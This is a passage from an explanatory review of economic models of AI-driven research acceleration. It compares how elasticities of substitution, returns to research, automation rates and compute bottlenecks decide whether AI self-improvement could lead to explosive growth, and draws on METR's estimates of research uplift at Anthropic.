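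This holds only if human tasks disappear that quickly. Tadepalli bases his central estimate of how research hours divide between long and short tasks on 15 tasks that took people between 4 and 18.5 hours. At the low end of his range, each doubling of the time horizon automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work. The returns for capability are then about 1.4 if σ is 0.61 but below 0.8 if σ is 0.3, so σ again determines whether growth explodes.

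With returns of 1.07, the explosion would also be very gradual. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research would raise the growth rate of technology by only about 5 per cent. A tenfold increase in the growth rate would take nearly 50 doublings.

### Simulators that put dates on the transition

Larger simulators track chips, software and automation over time, so they can produce dates as well as thresholds. An early example is the one in Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, simulates how AI replaces human labour in production and research. It also models the link between training spending and AI capabilities, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues leave out. They chose a simpler model because GATE has so many components that nobody can cleanly isolate its feedback loops.

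Both simulators include human tasks as a bottleneck by setting σ below 1. Tadepalli reports their values of σ and the value in a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh. The last column of the table uses the ceiling formula to illustrate how much output could rise if tasks that account for 90 per cent of spending became infinitely productive and nobody changed jobs.

| Model | σ | Largest possible rise in output |
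|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| GATE, central value | 0.61 | 37-fold |
| Davidson's 2023 model | 0.67 | about 100-fold |
| GATE, low end of range | 0.17 | 1.6-fold |
| GATE, high end of range | 0.83 | 76,000-fold |

These values are largely judgements based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. Tadepalli notes that no estimate exists of how easily AI replaces human researchers. He takes his own central value of 0.61 from GATE, so the agreement between the two models is not independent evidence. A simulator can calculate a date to the nearest month from such inputs, but the inputs are much less precise than that. Within GATE's range for σ, the economy could hardly grow until AI does the last tenth of the work, or it could become tens of thousands of times larger before then.

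The AI Futures Project, which published a forecast of rapid AI progress in 2025, emphasizes superhuman "research taste", the ability to choose research directions. In Tadepalli's model, an AI system that chose better than any person would count only as more efficient at a task it could already do. He accepts that his model therefore leaves out an explosion driven by better research choices. Better choices could also ease a shortage of chips, if AI researchers learned as much from one well-chosen experiment as people do from ten.

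## The view that the models give thresholds, not forecasts

To simulate the next few decades, a modeller has to know how research responds to every mixture of people, chips and AI systems, including mixtures that no laboratory has tried. Nobody knows this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that we can still work out whether AI progress would keep speeding up today if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of a few responses, each of which AI companies could start measuring now.

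"Recursive self-improvement" is a common name for AI that helps build better AI, but people use it for anything from coding assistants to fully autonomous laboratories. Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Halperin and Whitfill, avoid the term in their technical work. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up even when human labour, chips and other outside inputs stay fixed.

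### The core feedback loop

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, A is algorithmic efficiency, the same measure of software quality that Ho and Whitfill used. The model's "core feedback loop" is that better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable AI models help researchers find the next improvement.

They measure each link by the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1 per cent. This is an elasticity, but of a different kind from σ. These elasticities multiply along a chain. If a 1 per cent gain in algorithms raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in capability raises research effort by 0.3 per cent, then the gain in algorithms raises research effort by 0.6 per cent.

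Algorithms also affect the search for new algorithms directly, usually by making further ideas harder to find. In the idea production function, the strength of that effect is 1 − β. Write u for the response of research effort to capability and v for the response of capability to algorithms. Acceleration is self-sustaining if

(1 − β) + λ × u × v > 1.

The left side is the total elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithms improve by 1 per cent. If it is below 1, growth fizzles out. Subtracting 1 − β from both sides and dividing by β gives a shorter version:

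r × u × v > 1.

The software-only models assume that 1 per cent better software adds exactly 1 per cent to research effort, so u × v is 1 and the condition is the familiar r > 1. When AI does only part of research, u × v can be much smaller, and even an r of 2 may be too low. Full automation is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to meet the condition. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion, but it would not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough.

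All these elasticities describe the effect of a small change from where research stands today, so estimating them doesn't require knowing the whole curve. In some cases a company's accounts are enough, because if the company divides its research budget well, an input's cost share equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1 per cent more of that input. This is true for any value of σ, so σ affects how long the condition will hold but not today's threshold.

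### How shortages weaken the loop

When σ is below 1, each further addition of AI work contributes less than the one before, the same dampening that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues describe. The product r × u × v could therefore start well above 1 and fall below it within a few years.

Several shortages could have this effect, each by reducing u. AI systems may lack the judgement to choose good research directions and have to wait for people. They may also run out of compute for experiments, or of inference compute, the chips that run the AI researchers themselves.

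A shortage of data or training compute reduces v instead, because better algorithms then add less to what a finished model can do. Cunningham and colleagues cite two opposing views on data. Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, while Ho and co-authors argue that most of it lets developers get more out of the data they have. Algorithmic progress may also depend on ever larger training runs.

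Revenue from better AI could ease some of these shortages. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of the model but leave it out of their calculation. They expect the loop to be slower, and including it would require five more elasticities.

### Fifteen per cent per point

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks into one score. They treat each additional point as the same proportional gain in capability.

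| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | threefold a year | 2024 estimate for the initial training of language models |
| Growth of research effort | threefold a year | growth in staff and chips, with inference compute left out |
| Returns to research effort, r | 1 | the two growth rates are equal |
| Response of capability to algorithms, v | 6.5 | relationship between index scores and training compute |
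| Response of research effort to capability, u | unknown | almost none |

A v of 6.5 means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The figure comes from a regression of index scores on training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They mention no adjustment for a model's release date. Newer models tend to use both more compute and better algorithms, so without such an adjustment 6.5 would be too high.

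Nobody has measured u, so they calculate how large it would have to be to reach the threshold. With r at 1 and v at 6.5, u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must raise research effort by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

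Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the document that describes the model's abilities and risks), Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

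The fourfold gain and the 16 points come from different models, so even this comparison is approximate. In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Two inputs, u and inference compute, had almost no data behind them. Cunningham and colleagues found no figures on inference spending or its growth. They left inference out because it was probably a small expense until recently, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by its own AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If inference took 5 per cent of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year, research effort would grow about 3.6-fold a year. The threshold would then rise from 15 to 18 per cent if algorithmic progress stayed at threefold.

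### How firm the verdict is

Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates of algorithmic progress, which range up to tenfold a year when they include everything developers do to improve a model. The following table is an illustrative calculation that does not come from their paper. It holds the growth of research effort at threefold a year and v at 6.5.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Threshold per point | Fourfold uplift (9% per point) | Twofold uplift (4% per point) |
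|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% | below | below |
| 3.5-fold | 13% | below | below |
| 10-fold | 7% | above | below |

Replacing one published estimate with another halves the threshold and reverses the conclusion. If the true uplift was only twofold, the conclusion reverses again. The calculation is weak evidence because either of these uncertain inputs can change its result.

Still, the combination that produces an acceleration is the least plausible of the six. If algorithms improve tenfold a year and v is 6.5, better algorithms alone would add 15 points to the index every year. Claude gained only 16 points in the more than a year between 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, and some of that gain should be due to growing training compute. Anyone who accepts the tenfold estimate should therefore probably use a lower v, which would raise the threshold again.

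The fourfold uplift is also doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says it is unclear what the number means and that Anthropic has published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. A July note from METR (2026) estimated researchers' uplift from the amount of code Anthropic produces. One version of the calculation gave 2.3 to 2.7, but the true value could be lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or writes code that wasn't much needed. The note also reports that the Mythos system card puts the uplift for Anthropic's research as a whole "well short of" twofold.

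A lower figure for research as a whole makes sense, because staff are only one input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. With that share, if σ is 1, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or about 3 per cent per point, which is far below even the 7 per cent threshold.

Their paper describes a second way to estimate u but doesn't calculate a result with it. The method is to multiply the share of research spending that goes to inference by γ, which measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Research from 2023 implies a γ between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, u reaches 0.15 only if inference takes about half of all research spending. For u to have averaged 9 per cent, inference would have had to average at least 29 per cent of spending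 over a period when it was mostly a minor expense. Either the survey's estimate of the benefit of AI is too high or the old estimate of γ is too low for today's models.

The futurist Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, separately calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Comparing 15 per cent with 9 per cent suggests a gap of only 1.7 times, but correcting for salaries raises it to about five times, at the lower end of Naam's range.

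These figures are all averages over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to rise, and they point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Over the latest few points, u could be above the threshold even if its average is well below it. A new model that doubled research effort would meet the 15 per cent condition if it scored no more than about 4.5 points above the last one.

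Recent evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI's contribution is growing. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR assessment, which estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance.

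METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics still attribute Anthropic's progress to its rapidly growing spending on compute. Both can be right, since a company can also buy chips for experiments and AI workers. If a company's pace of progress doubles while it keeps adding chips, that shows that AI is helping, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if the company stopped adding them.

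### Why a threshold has no date

Suppose AI research crosses the threshold tomorrow, with algorithms improving threefold a year, and all the elasticities stay constant. The time until progress is ten times as fast then depends on how far the total elasticity exceeds 1.

| Total elasticity | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|
| 1.01 | 82 years |
| 1.1 | 8 years |
| 1.5 | 20 months |

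Even someone who knew r × u × v exactly would find these illustrative times hard to predict, because the speed also depends on β, as in the 17-month calculation. With a product of 1.2, the tenfold pace arrives after 4 years if β is 1 and after 16 years if β is 0.25.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes the delay between an improvement in capability and the moment it makes research more productive. Two companies with equally strong feedback could therefore accelerate at very different rates if their delays differ.

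The model also does not predict when the product might reach 1. Cunningham and colleagues propose estimating this by tracking the product over time and extrapolating. That would be a forecast, but it would need several reliable measurements of u, and none exists yet.

### Growth spurts

Constant elasticities are unlikely, because AI will probably improve some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose that training requires two processes, each using half the compute, and AI helps with only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training needs 55 per cent as much compute, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If AI makes it a hundred times as efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.98-fold, and no further improvement to that process alone can bring the overall gain to twofold. Progress on the first process could accelerate for a while and speed up overall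 efficiency gains, but the second process would then limit them. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

A spurt can also end when an algorithm approaches its limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50 per cent of the chip's maximum speed, no human or AI programmer can more than double the code's speed. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

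Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. It can clear the low branches quickly, but more robots of the same kind won't reach the high ones. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, an agent followed this pattern when it tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It found improvements cheaply at first, but made hardly any further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

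The agent's results came from a single run on one problem, so they can't show how far agents would get in a whole laboratory. But they are relevant to a loop that the 15 per cent calculation leaves out, in which AI makes its own inference cheaper and the company spends the savings on running more AI researchers. This loop could push progress over the threshold even if the core loop alone was too weak. It would add little, though, if the extra researchers soon ran out of improvements to find.

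A spurt that ends early may still matter a great deal. If training became 100 times as efficient before the remaining bottleneck ended the spurt, a v of 6.5 would imply a gain of 30 points on the index, nearly twice the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The core loop requires AI to get better at improving algorithms, but not at treating patients or running a factory. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help with algorithmic research, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI's narrow capabilities could improve explosively while the economy hardly changed.

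They expect narrow acceleration to come first because the work is easy to check. An AI system can time thousands of versions of a program and keep the fastest. Other software work, games and much of mathematics offer similar feedback. By contrast, it could take years to find out whether a hospital reorganisation worked.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, another condition has to hold:

total elasticity + change in the pass-through > 1.

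The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities improve when algorithms improve by 1 per cent. The second term is the percentage by which that same improvement changes the pass-through. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating, but each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms reduces the pass-through by 0.3 per cent. The sum is 0.9, which is below 1, so progress in broad capabilities slows down. This could happen if medicine or management needed kinds of data that algorithmic research could not supply.

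Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the separation is a simplification. An AI system used only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, which would help it in almost any job. They think such spillovers are possible but don't estimate their likelihood.

Most existing measurements are narrow. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index behind its Anthropic estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. The same problem affects the 15 per cent threshold, which is also in index points. An index dominated by coding and mathematics could rise quickly without much effect on GDP, so crossing the threshold would be weak evidence of economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence of how much a gain in capability raises output.

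### What companies could publish

They end their review of each input with a request for data.

| Unknown quantity | What Cunningham and colleagues ask for |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | computing power used to train models since 2024, and efficiency gains at several scales |
| Growth of research effort | annual research spending with an index of input prices, and staff numbers by role and seniority |
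| AI's share of research spending | spending on inference, by research area and over time |
| Need for experimental compute | spending on experiments, and managers' estimates of progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both |
| Response of research effort to better models | randomised trials, tests on real training problems, interviews about AI's weaknesses and the share of technical advances that AI produces |

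The randomised trial would fill the largest gap. A company could randomly assign teams a newer or an older model, then compare their progress. If the models were only one point apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 9 per cent gain from a 15 per cent gain, which would be hard because research progress is irregular. Using models further apart would make the effect easier to detect, but the result would be an average over a range in which u may vary.

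Hardly any of this information is public. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how much research the leading companies have automated, how much compute they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

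Companies have a commercial reason to keep this kind of evidence private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

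Companies might be more willing to publish an estimate of r × u × v than the data behind it, because the estimate doesn't reveal which techniques are working. Outsiders would then have to trust whoever did the calculation, unless an independent evaluator could repeat it with the company's data.

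## Where the forecasts part

The forecasts so far range from incomes 13 per cent above trend in 2060 to a singularity within six years. The models behind them describe different things and use different assumptions.

| Model | What grows | σ | Automated share | r | Chips | Kind of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, private business | GDP | 0.3 | 81% of all tasks in 2023, then 1.7% of the rest each year at first | 0.33 | grow with other capital | growth path |
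| Jones and Tonetti, computing | GDP | 0.3 | about 4% of the rest each year at first | 0.33 | grow with other capital | infinite income around 2060 |
| Benjamin Jones | pace of research | 0.5 | chosen case by case | not used | bought from a fixed budget | one-time speed-up |
| Chan and colleagues | AI software | no bottleneck | 100% of AI research from the start | 1.39 | fixed | tenfold pace after 17 months |
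| Forethought | AI software | no ceiling from scarce chips, but a lower r | 100% of AI research from the start | 0.4–3.6 | fixed | probability of a very fast year |
| Tadepalli | AI software | 0.61 | human-only share of AI research falls by over two thirds a year | 1.07 | fixed | threshold |
| Davidson and colleagues | GDP, software and chips | 1 | all software research, 5% of the rest | 1 for software, 5 for chips, 0.32 for other research | improve, and grow with output | threshold, and a singularity within six years |
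| Cunningham and colleagues | algorithms and AI capabilities | not needed | today's | 1 | fixed | threshold |

### Software, capabilities and GDP

Only two of the models, Jones and Tonetti's and Davidson and colleagues', simulate GDP, so only their forecasts contradict each other directly. The others describe research or AI software, which could speed up enormously while GDP barely grows. In Jones and Tonetti's example, even infinite productivity in today's software industry would add only about 2 per cent to GDP at σ = 0.5.

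There is some evidence that capabilities and output can diverge in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, a period when AI capabilities improved a great deal. Even Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, accept that superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

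Software can also improve faster than AI capabilities. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, even explosive growth in A adds nothing to capability until the company buys more chips.

The gap between software and GDP closes if AI learns to do most other work too, and then the speed of that change matters as much as the ceiling. Two economists who agree on σ and the ceiling could therefore expect very different growth in the 2030s. Spread over 40 years, the 19 per cent gain from infinitely productive cognitive work at σ = 0.3 adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, which would be hard to notice. Spread over five years, it adds 3.5 points a year, more than doubling the American growth rate during that period.

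Some forecasts also start from different dates. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is about AI research today, while Chan and colleagues' 17 months begin only after full automation. Chan and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

The values of r in the table are less comparable than they look. Jones and Tonetti's value of one third is for ideas across the whole economy. It comes from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort by spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. Chan and colleagues count only labour, because the stock of chips is fixed in their scenario. They point out that this makes r lower than it would be if all the inputs grew together, so the difference in definition can't explain why their value is higher. Software research may have better returns than research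 in general.

Growth can also be both slow to arrive and explosive. In Jones and Tonetti's computing scenario, it explodes, but only after about 40 years. They regard their two scenarios as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture. Neither scenario comes close to a singularity within six years.

The two models really do disagree on this last point. Both include the same loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more machines. But Davidson and colleagues set σ to 1 and assume software research is already automated at the start, while Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3 and assume laboratories automate no faster than factories.

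### Feedback strength near 1

In Jones and Tonetti's baseline, growth explodes if feedback strength, Φ, is above 1. They check their historical results for values of σ from 0.1 to 0.5, but report Φ only for 0.3. Their shortcut for estimating it gives the other values:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.7%/(1 − σ)) / 3%.

People improve at a rate of 0.5 per cent, the automation rate is 1.7 per cent and total output grows at 3 per cent. The next table changes σ and holds the other numbers fixed. These are illustrative calculations, not results from their paper.

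| σ | Φ | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 4% a year |
| 0.3 | 0.98 | 41% a year |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | explodes |

The conclusion changes at σ = 0.32, which is within the range Jones and Tonetti consider and barely above their central value, and nobody can measure σ to two decimal places.

When Φ is just below 1, the long-run growth rate, Φn/(1 − Φ), is so sensitive to Φ that it is almost meaningless. The full formula's Φ of 0.95 gives 19 per cent a year. The shortcut's unrounded value at σ = 0.3 is 0.976, which gives the 41 per cent in the table, but rounding it to 0.98 first would give 49 per cent. The rate also depends on continued population growth. Without it, economic growth would eventually stop for any Φ below 1.

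The verdict has little effect on forecasts for the next few decades, as Jones and Tonetti's forecast for 2060 changed only slightly between January and March. With Φ at 1.3 and initial growth of 2 per cent, the rough formula for the time until income becomes infinite gives about 170 years.

Changing σ alone is also doubtful. In the historical accounting, a σ of 0.5 already seemed to fit badly with ChatGPT's automation rate, and with a lower rate of 1.2 per cent, Φ returns to 0.97. The historical growth rate constrains the combination of σ and the automation rate more than it constrains either separately.

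### A ceiling on the software-only model

The 17-month calculation has the opposite problem, because it contains no bottleneck. Research effort rises in step with software, however good the software becomes. A simple way to add one is to cap research effort at ten times its initial level while keeping λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01.

Until effort reaches that limit, the pace of progress rises with A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. When software has improved tenfold, the pace is 10^0.39 times today's, or about 2.5 times. From then on, effort stays constant while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. The next table compares this ceiling with a much higher one. Its illustrative results start from the same 4.5-month doubling time as the original calculation.

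| Largest possible rise in research effort | Peak pace relative to today | Time until the peak | Time until the pace is back to today's | Most progress in any 12 months, in years at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.5 | 10 months | 14 months | 1.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 15 | 16 months | 22 months | 4.2 |

With the lower ceiling, there is hardly an explosion at all. With the higher one, the burst lasts less than two years, but software improves about 14,000-fold before the pace returns to today's. The difference between such a burst and a true explosion might not matter much to people living through it.

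If AI does 90 per cent of research, measured by cost, σ = 0.5 gives the tenfold ceiling and σ = 0.75 gives the thousandfold ceiling. Both values are within the range of published assumptions.

The peaks of 2.5 and 15 also depend on research effort growing as fast as software until it suddenly hits the ceiling. In an ordinary CES function, the human tasks slow research from the start. Progress then accelerates only while AI's cost share stays above 1/r, or about 72 per cent. That share starts at 90 per cent but falls as AI work becomes abundant. With σ at 0.5, it drops below 72 per cent once software has improved about 3.5-fold.

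The next table gives the peak pace, relative to today's, for three versions of the bottleneck. In all of them AI does 90 per cent of research.

| How the bottleneck works | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks slow research from the start | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Effort keeps up with software until it reaches the ceiling | 2.5 | 15 |
| Effort keeps up, and researchers move to the remaining tasks | 6 | 36 |

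These differences are large for models that share the same σ, automated share and returns to research. The last row resembles Tadepalli's model, in which people can switch to whatever work AI can't do. The first row is closer to a laboratory where specialists can't change jobs and every project needs some of their time.

The high value of λ inflates all these peaks. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, which leaves r unchanged, the figures in the middle row fall to about 1.9 and 7. On the other hand, the table holds AI's share at 90 per cent. If that share rose to 99 per cent during the burst, the ceiling would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

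A fixed supply of chips can limit the pace of software progress even when no human tasks remain. In an example from *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, where σ is about 0.83, adding unlimited superintelligent researchers to today's chips would at first make software progress about 30 times as fast. The pace would then slow as ideas got harder to find. If β were 1.01, it would return to today's level after about six months, by which time software would have improved nearly 30-fold.

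### Ratios of past growth rates

The two camps disagree about σ, but they estimate feedback in much the same way. In the idea production function, technology grows at the rate E^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if λ times the growth rate of research effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. On a balanced growth path, therefore,

r = λ/β = growth of technology / growth of research effort.

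Ho and Whitfill's 0.96 for OpenAI is a ratio of two continuous growth rates, 1.1 divided by 1.15, where 1.1 means tripling each year. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is the same kind of ratio, and the estimates from paper counts that Chan and colleagues use also assume steady software progress. Jones and Tonetti start their simulation with ideas growing at 1 per cent a year and output at 3 per cent, which matches their r of one third.

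Φ is also a ratio of this kind. On a balanced growth path, it equals the growth rate of income per person divided by the growth rate of total output. For the United States, that is roughly 2 per cent divided by 3 per cent, or 0.67. Putting 0.67 into the formula for long-run growth gives 2 per cent a year, which continues the past rate indefinitely.

Jones and Tonetti get a much higher Φ mainly because they expect the drag from the catch-all term Z, 0.6 points a year, to fade, and so leave it out. Subtracting it from the growth in the shortcut would give a Φ of 0.78 and long-run growth of about 3.5 per cent. Most of the difference between 2 per cent and 19 per cent thus comes from an unexplained residual.

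If growth was not steady, the ratio differs from the true r. The correction to add is the rate at which technology growth is speeding up, divided by β times the growth of research effort. Suppose the growth rate of software was rising by 10 per cent a year while Ho and Whitfill's data accumulated. With β at 1, their estimate of 0.96 would become about 1.04, which is above the threshold. If software progress was slowing, the correction would lower the estimate.

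If the equation is right, steady growth is a more reasonable assumption for AI software than for the whole economy. After the growth of research effort changes, the gap between actual and steady growth shrinks at a rate of β times the growth of technology. For the economy, Jones and Tonetti use a β of 3 and technology growth of 1 per cent a year, so closing half the gap takes about 23 years. For software, with β at 1 and efficiency tripling every year, it takes less than eight months. Cunningham and colleagues also consider balanced growth a reasonable benchmark for the past, because algorithmic progress has been fairly smooth. They don't expect it to hold if AI starts to drive its own improvement, and they list measuring r without assuming balanced growth as future work.

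A steady past can be used to predict an unsteady future without contradiction, but it contains little information about bottlenecks. When researchers, chips and technology all grow together, their growth rates can be used to estimate r but reveal almost nothing about σ, which matters when one input becomes abundant and the others don't, as would happen in an explosion on fixed chips.

### The remaining disagreements

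The most important unknown for software-only models is the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and experimental compute. If σ is 1 or more, a fixed stock of chips does not cap research effort. If labour and compute have equal cost shares, unlimited research labour could raise research effort 32-fold when σ is 0.83, but could only double it when σ is 0.5.

For GDP, the path of automation matters more. At the initial rate in Jones and Tonetti's historical scenario, halving human work would take about 40 years. Tadepalli's central estimate for AI research implies a halving every seven months. Both figures could be right, since they describe different kinds of work. If so, the disagreement is about how soon the rest of the economy will start to automate at a pace like that of AI research.

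The equations may also fail when growth is very fast. Economists developed the idea production function for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. At the end of the 17-month calculation, software doubles about every two weeks, a rate far outside the range of the data that support the equation.

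## Can more researchers make up for scarce experimental compute?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, usually by training a model and measuring whether it improved, and these tests use chips. If careful thinking can replace some of the tests, a growing AI workforce can keep speeding up research with a fixed stock of chips. Otherwise, the researchers end up waiting for chips to run their tests. Here σ measures how far research labour can replace experimental compute.

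As before, a fixed supply of chips caps research effort if σ is below 1, and acceleration requires r to exceed 1 if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, more labour always helps, but doubling labour alone adds less than doubling both labour and chips, so r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. With the compute share of two thirds that Ho and Whitfill used, r would have to exceed 3. Across their range of compute shares, 0.59 to 0.75, the threshold would be between 2.4 and 4, which is more than any of their central estimates of r.

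### Hiring people or renting chips

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimate σ from the way four AI companies divided their budgets between staff and chips. Over the past decade computation became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace people with computation should have responded by using far more of it per employee. If companies minimise their costs and research effort is a CES function of the two inputs, then

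ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p),

where K is research compute, L is staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computation. The slope of this line is σ. If computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff and companies use ten times as much of it per employee, σ is 1. If they use only about three times as much, σ is 0.5.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. That makes 25 yearly observations, although the results list 27. All prices are in 2023 dollars.

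| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook headcounts, roughly one a year | researchers are a constant fraction of all staff |
| Wages | accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job adverts, salary websites and news reports for the rest | where accounts are missing, a "level III" researcher is typical and salary is 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | rental rates for the chips each company probably used | owning chips costs about the same as renting them |
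| Research compute | Epoch AI's estimates of the compute behind each company's notable models | research always uses a third as much compute as training |

Whitfill and Wu also give each company its own constant, which removes lasting differences in productivity between companies. They then estimate a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute look like strong substitutes. The standard error, a measure of the likely chance error, is 0.34, or 0.66 when they calculate it by simulation.

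Another version of the model assumes that experiments have to grow with the models, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. It counts near-frontier experiments, measured as research compute divided by the compute of the company's own training runs. Better algorithms don't increase this number, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the frontier model in the same proportion. This version adds the logarithm of training compute to the regression, which gives a σ of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 by simulation). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

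Whitfill and Wu repeated both versions with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
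| Local wages used to predict relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 is an exception. Because it is below 1, fixed chips would impose a ceiling on research effort even in the version that favours an explosion. The ceiling would be high, about a 30-fold rise if labour's cost share is a third. Still, changing how they calculate one price moves the estimate across 1, the threshold that determines whether there is a ceiling.

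### Why the same data give both answers

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that over ten years computation becomes ten times cheaper relative to staff, while a company's training runs grow 10,000-fold and its staff grows 20-fold. If research compute is always a third of training compute, it also grows 10,000-fold, or 500-fold per employee. A tenfold change in relative prices alongside a 500-fold change in relative quantities implies a σ of about 2.7.

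Counting experiments instead of computation gives a σ of about 0.4. A near-frontier experiment needs 10,000 times as much computation as before, so it costs 1,000 times as much relative to an employee. The company has 20 times the staff but runs the same number of these experiments, so experiments per employee have fallen only 20-fold.

The company's compute bill has grown 50-fold relative to its wage bill, which fits two explanations. If computation was getting cheaper, the company was choosing to replace people with compute. If experiments were getting more expensive, it spent more on them because it couldn't replace them with people. Spending data alone can't show which explanation is right.

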